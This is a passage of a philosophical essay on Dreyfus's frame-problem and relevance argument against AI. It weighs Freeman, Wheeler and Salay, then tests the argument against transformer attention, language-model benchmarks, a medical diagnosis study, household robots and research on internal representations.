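Dreyfus had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of how rabbits learn smells. When a hungry rabbit finds a carrot by sniffing, eating it strengthens the connections between cells that were active together in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. The next time the rabbit is hungry and smells something similar, the whole bulb becomes active, and its activity settles into one of several stable patterns, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. Freeman found that these patterns, which he called attractors, reflect what a smell means to the rabbit, not just the chemical in the air. He also found that learning a new smell slightly changes the patterns for all the others, whereas adding an entry to an ordinary computer memory doesn't change the existing ones.

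Dreyfus thought this showed how a brain could respond to what matters without having to look for it. The pattern itself makes the rabbit ready to eat, so the brain does not need to work out separately what the smell is good for. Similarly, he said, people in a classroom ignore the chalk dust in the corners but open a window when the room gets too warm, because experience has taught them which changes are important. He suggested that people can switch to a different context because other familiar situations stay at the edge of their attention and can draw them in. Freeman had reported that the rabbit's whole set of patterns collapses and forms again with every sniff, which would stop the brain from getting stuck in one of them.

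This account is plausible for familiar situations, but the hard cases are the unfamiliar ones. Dreyfus returned to his example of the horse that is allergic to goldenrod, and admitted that the ability to see the relevance of such a fact "seems magical". He then claimed that the mystery goes away once we think of ourselves as coping with the world directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he never explains how people work out what is relevant in such cases. The objection is a good one, because describing how a rabbit learns about carrots does little to explain how a bettor connects pollen with racing when he has never had a reason to before.

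Freeman's rabbit may also use representations. Freeman and Dreyfus both denied that the patterns represent carrots, but a pattern that reflects what a smell means and guides what the rabbit does next comes close to being a representation.

### Whether representation is to blame

The philosopher Michael Wheeler, whose 2005 book Dreyfus was reviewing, shared Dreyfus's interest in Heidegger but wanted to keep some representations. One of his examples is a robot, described by Franceschini and colleagues in 1992, that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, its motion detectors pick up the edges of nearby objects. The robot makes a temporary map of the directions to avoid, adds the direction of the light, and chooses the safe heading closest to that direction. It never works out an object's shape or absolute position. Wheeler calls states like this map action-oriented representations.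 They represent objects only as things to steer around, so the robot has no store of neutral facts to sort through.

Dreyfus replied that this only moved the problem, because a system with many action-oriented representations would still have to find the ones relevant to its situation. "All representational states are part of the problem," he wrote, and he insisted that our most basic way of coping involves no representations.

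In 2008 Wheeler answered that the robot has representations and no difficulty with relevance, so representations cannot be what causes the difficulty. But he distinguished acting well within a context from switching between an unlimited range of contexts, and admitted that special-purpose mechanisms like the robot's do not explain switching. He hoped that networks whose parts constantly change one another's roles might explain it, and he agreed with Dreyfus that such networks would switch contexts without using representations. Researchers had used such networks to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, but Wheeler conceded that the evidence was "far from decisive".

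Wheeler was right that a machine can use representations without running into the relevance problem, but his robot avoids the problem the same way Brooks's robots do, by having only one task. Switching contexts is harder, and neither Wheeler nor Dreyfus could point to a machine that did it well, with or without representations.

Salay's *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* takes the objection further. She accepts that the regress defeats any system that starts with meaningless facts and must work out what they mean in the present situation. In her view this rules out disembodied systems, which do not get their knowledge from their own dealings with the world, and putting a ready-made database into a robot would not solve the problem. But Dreyfus never showed that an embodied system cannot have representations. Thinking may use them even if it develops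 out of a simpler activity that does not, just as dancing can follow music although movement in general does not.

This is a sound objection to the last step of the brothers' argument, but Salay's conclusion about disembodied systems is less secure. The regress concerns rules and contexts, and none of its premises mentions a body. A system that learned what matters in some other way might also escape it. Salay suggests testing whether a system is embodied by asking whether the frame problem can arise for it. But that would make it true by definition that only embodied systems can escape the problem, so no machine could prove her wrong.

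Dreyfus separately argued that what matters to people depends on their needs, their size, how they move and the culture they live in. He concluded that even a machine built on Freeman's model would need a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. Computers with such models, he wrote, "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". This claim was bolder than his forecast about symbolic AI because it also applied to neural networks. It would be wrong if a machine without such a body could learn what matters to people in another way, for example from what they have written.

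In a book by Nicholas Fearn published in 2007, Hubert Dreyfus says of the argument, "I figure I won," on the grounds that AI researchers had given up. His claim was reasonable for symbolic AI, which few researchers still expected to produce common sense, but researchers were still working on neural networks. Dreyfus died in April 2017, about seven weeks before researchers at Google published the network design behind today's language models.

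## Language models and robots as a test, to December 2026

The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, made it possible to build language models that answer questions on almost any subject. These models therefore provide a test of the Dreyfus brothers' argument, which Brooks's robots could not do because they had only a few things to detect.

### How attention selects what matters

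*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that does not yet depend on the rest of the text. The vectors then pass through many layers, and in each layer a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, drawing more from some than from others. After enough layers, the vector for "it" can carry information about what "it" refers to in that text.

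The proportions come from a short calculation. In each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by three tables of numbers learned in training, which gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is:

- w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)), where s(i, j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d

The score s is high when the query of token i matches the key of token j. The number d is the length of the lists, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The model then adds up the tokens' values in proportion to their weights and uses the total to revise token i's vector.

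In the story where Jack will make Janet return a kite, suppose the scores for "it" are 3 for the kite Janet wants to buy, 1 for the kite Jack already has and 0 for Jack. The weights are then about 84%, 11% and 4%, so "it" takes most of its information from the new kite. I made these scores up, and a real model combines many such calculations in every layer. In a story about marbles, the vectors and therefore the weights would be different, so nobody has to write a rule about kites and then add an exception for marbles.

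Attention compares each token with everything before it, which takes about half a million comparisons per calculation in a text of 1,000 tokens. Dennett's R2D1 also inspected everything before discarding most of it, but it was working through an endless series of consequences. Attention has a finite number of tokens to compare, and each comparison is a quick multiplication. Knowledge from outside the text, such as the fact that horses can have allergies, is in the model's learned numbers. A standard transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for each comparison however much it has learned, so it does not search through facts one by one.

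### Whether training hides the regress

The model applies its learned numbers to every text by the same arithmetic, so it needs no second rule for applying them, and the regress of contexts stops there. Dreyfus had accepted that the regress also stops somewhere in people, in fixed responses that learning later changes.

Finding good values for the numbers during training needs no rules of relevance either, so the regress does not return there. A procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the numbers to make that token more probable. This works because people wrote the text, and what they wrote next usually depended on what mattered. A model that connects "it" with the wrong kite will tend to predict the rest of the story badly.

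Dreyfus expected programmers to need experts' rules, which lose what makes experts good. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, argue that he overlooked another possibility, that a machine can use records of what experts did. Their early example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that strong players had made successfully from the same position. Martin and Williams compare this store to an early language model, but Deep Blue looked for exact matches. A language model mostly deals with texts that nobody has written before, and the hard part is generalising from similar ones.

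The brothers came close to describing such a system in *Mind over Machine*. In a passage that Reynolds quotes, they wrote that AI would be "stuck with some version of the frame problem" unless "representations of past experiences encoded in terms of salience" could directly shape how a program organised its present situation. A trained transformer fits this description fairly well, although it does not store past experiences as separate records.

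A model may still learn the wrong similarities, as in the legend of the tanks. Millière and Buckner cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which trivial changes to an easy puzzle made models fail, which suggests that the models were responding to the puzzle's resemblance to a familiar one. A model that escapes the regress can succeed, but only tests can show how often it does.

### Tests modelled on the frame problem

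In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave 13 language models the role of a city guide and a list of ten facts, including that mimosa was in bloom in the park, an apartment building was about to collapse, and trains were running late. The models had to say which facts affected the route to the library. Then the path near the café closed, and the visitor decided to take a train to a museum afterwards, which made the previously irrelevant train delays relevant.

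Each model tried the task five times, and Oka had GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, mark the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, three other commercial models averaged between 41 and 47, and the small open models averaged between 0 and 28. Oka gives no human scores for comparison. The better models could sort a short list of facts and revise it when the task changed, which is useful. The larger limitation is that the models were given the list, so they did not have to search for the relevant facts themselves. Dennett's R1D1 would have saved its battery if somebody had given it a list of ten facts that included the bomb being on the wagon.

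Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on something closer to the narrow frame problem. The models were given a description of a small world of blocks, or of crates and trucks, and a series of up to 19 actions, and had to work out what was true at the end. Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that an action had not affected, or failed to update the state of one that it had. For example, after moving one block off another, a model might miss that the lower block now had nothing on it. Wu and Liu connect these mistakes to the frame problem and to the related problem of indirect effects.

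The ProRAC method calls the model separately for each action and makes it write out the state of every object before continuing. On questions about the state of a world of crates and trucks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 74% to 95%. On the easiest set of problems, with at most five actions, all three models tested reached 100%. The method also made some results worse. In a world with a long list of connections between places, GPT-4o's accuracy on the same kind of question fell from 80% to 53%.

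A program using Reiter's axioms would make none of these mistakes once someone had described the world in logic. The models were therefore weak at the part of the frame problem that logicians had already solved. Wu and Liu infer that models which fail in such "toy" worlds are even less likely to succeed in open-ended ones. This doesn't follow, because keeping track of many small changes is a different ability from noticing what matters. A person might lose count of the crates and still see at once that a bomb on the wagon is important. Newer models have overtaken those in both studies.

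### Work without a list of relevant facts

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave real freelance projects to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through many steps. They counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

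A client never writes down everything that would make a piece of work unacceptable, so an agent that meets a professional standard has worked out many of the requirements itself. The successes are evidence that a machine can find what matters without a list, although the client has already done some of the selecting by writing the brief. The failures are harder to interpret, because an agent may understand what the client wants and still be unable to produce it.

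Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, comes closer to the relevance problem because much of the information was missing at the start. The MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

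To do this, the system had to think of the right question, as a bettor must think to ask whether a horse has allergies. But it always knew that its task was to find a diagnosis, so the study did not test whether it could recognise that the task had changed. The simulated cases also consisted of findings that somebody had already noticed, so they left out most of the skill of noticing that something is wrong. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes experienced nurses who see this from a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register it.

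Language models have no body, and their training is very unlike a human upbringing. The brothers' 1992 conditions for human-like generalisation therefore imply that the models should have done badly at both kinds of work.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Bodily skill was the brothers' model case. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described a neural network that controlled robots in homes that were not in its training data. The network was trained on data from several kinds of robot and on images and text from the web. Given a command and the view from the robot's cameras, it chose the next small task, put it into words, and generated the movements. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms, but they still made mistakes in choosing tasks and in carrying them out.

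Nobody had given these robots a map of the kitchen or a fixed response to each object, so they went well beyond Brooks's robots and Pengi. But the command had already set the context. Cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen does not show that a robot would stop cleaning if it smelled gas, or if a child climbed onto the counter. Reynolds similarly argues that driverless cars have trouble with something new, such as a kangaroo in the road.

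The robots also fit poorly with the brothers' account of skilled coping, because this network describes the next step in words before the robot moves. People may produce skilled action differently.

### Whether neural networks use representations

If these systems use representations to find what matters, then using representations does not prevent a machine from finding it. Millière and Buckner give two conditions that most theories of representation share. An internal state must carry reliable information about something, and the system must use that information in a way that affects its behavior.

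Researchers can test whether a network contains a piece of information and whether it uses it. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer. A researcher can train a simple program, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, and the researcher can erase it to see whether the network starts choosing the wrong verbs. Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that removing this representation did make the network worse at the task. This is a very small case of relevance, since the network must use one noun and ignore another.

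Othello-GPT provides evidence from outside grammar. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this network in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet probes could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to indicate a different piece on one square, the network changed its next move to one that was legal on the altered board.

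Later work found that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that it has a single, coherent model of the game, but the rules still amount to a patchy representation of it. Training also produced many rules of the kind that Dreyfus thought nobody could finish writing down, though only for a board game.

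More recent findings are mixed. In 2025, Y. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to follow short programs in which one variable takes its value from another. It began with shallow shortcuts and ended with a general method that worked whatever the variables were. In the same year, G. Kim and colleagues found that language models have a general mechanism for judging whether an argument is valid, but that their knowledge of the world can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable. People make the same mistake, which is a failure of relevance because whether a conclusion is believable has no bearing on whether it follows.

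Some philosophers think that a representation must not only carry information and be used, but also be able to be wrong, which requires that it have the function of tracking one thing and not another. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that learning to predict the next token does not give a network's states the function of tracking the world. Mollo and Millière reply that later training, which rewards accurate answers, can give them this function even if the model has no body or senses. Their reply is persuasive for facts that trainers check, but it is less clear how far it extends to the rest of what a model has learned.

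There is good evidence that neural networks use representations under the broad definition. The case is much weaker under the narrow definition, because these representations are not sentences that people wrote. Dreyfus could have denied that they are representations, as he did with the patterns in Freeman's rabbits. But he would then have had to accept that an ordinary computer can run a system that copes without representations, and his objection to representations would no longer apply to the most successful kind of AI.

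### Whether relevance still comes from outside

Dreyfus still has defenders. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid wrote that AI had come close to common sense only superficially, because machines predict what they should do without knowing what they are doing. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". We cannot infer what a model has learned to do to predict text well just from the fact that it was trained to predict text. The objection also has little bearing on the relevance problem, which is about whether a system finds what matters, since a diagnosis reached by prediction can still be correct.

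Reynolds objects more specifically to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Some supporters hold that the brain deals with relevance by giving more weight to signals it expects to be reliable. Reynolds replies that this renames relevance without explaining it. The brain must also come up with hypotheses before it can weigh them. When Sherlock Holmes sees a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake, the difficult part is thinking of the snake. Kiverstein and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, accept that most versions specify the range of possibilities in advance, so relevance still comes from outside. Linson and colleagues disagree, arguing that expectations built up through evolution and experience remove the problem.

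Reynolds is right that a method for comparing hypotheses does not explain where they come from. His objection is weaker against language models, which can generate hypotheses that nobody has listed. They learned to do this from human writing, but people also learn much of what matters from others. If learning from others disqualified a machine, it would also disqualify the child in Dreyfus's own example, who grows up in a culture.

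Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, places the outside source after training as well as before it, arguing that a model's output counts as correct or justified only because people assess it and take responsibility for it. Fenoglio places the argument in Dreyfus's tradition but attributes the problem to the model's lack of a position in human practices instead of its lack of a body. Fenoglio acknowledges that more capable models would make no difference. The argument is therefore relevant to who should answer for a model's wrong diagnosis, but it gives no reason to expect the diagnosis to be wrong. As with Salay's test for embodiment, no performance by a machine could count against it.

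Rousse, who has written with Stuart Dreyfus in defence of the five-stage model, concedes much more about performance. He and Scapini write that AI lets novices produce work of expert quality, like an elevator that skips the floors on which people used to learn. They think experts will increasingly direct and check machines' work, using judgement that "no algorithm can automate". This last claim rests partly on responsibility, which people may have good reasons to keep whatever machines can do. They also worry that AI will remove the junior jobs in which people acquire that judgement, and they leave open whether the new kind of expertise will last or give way to fuller automation.
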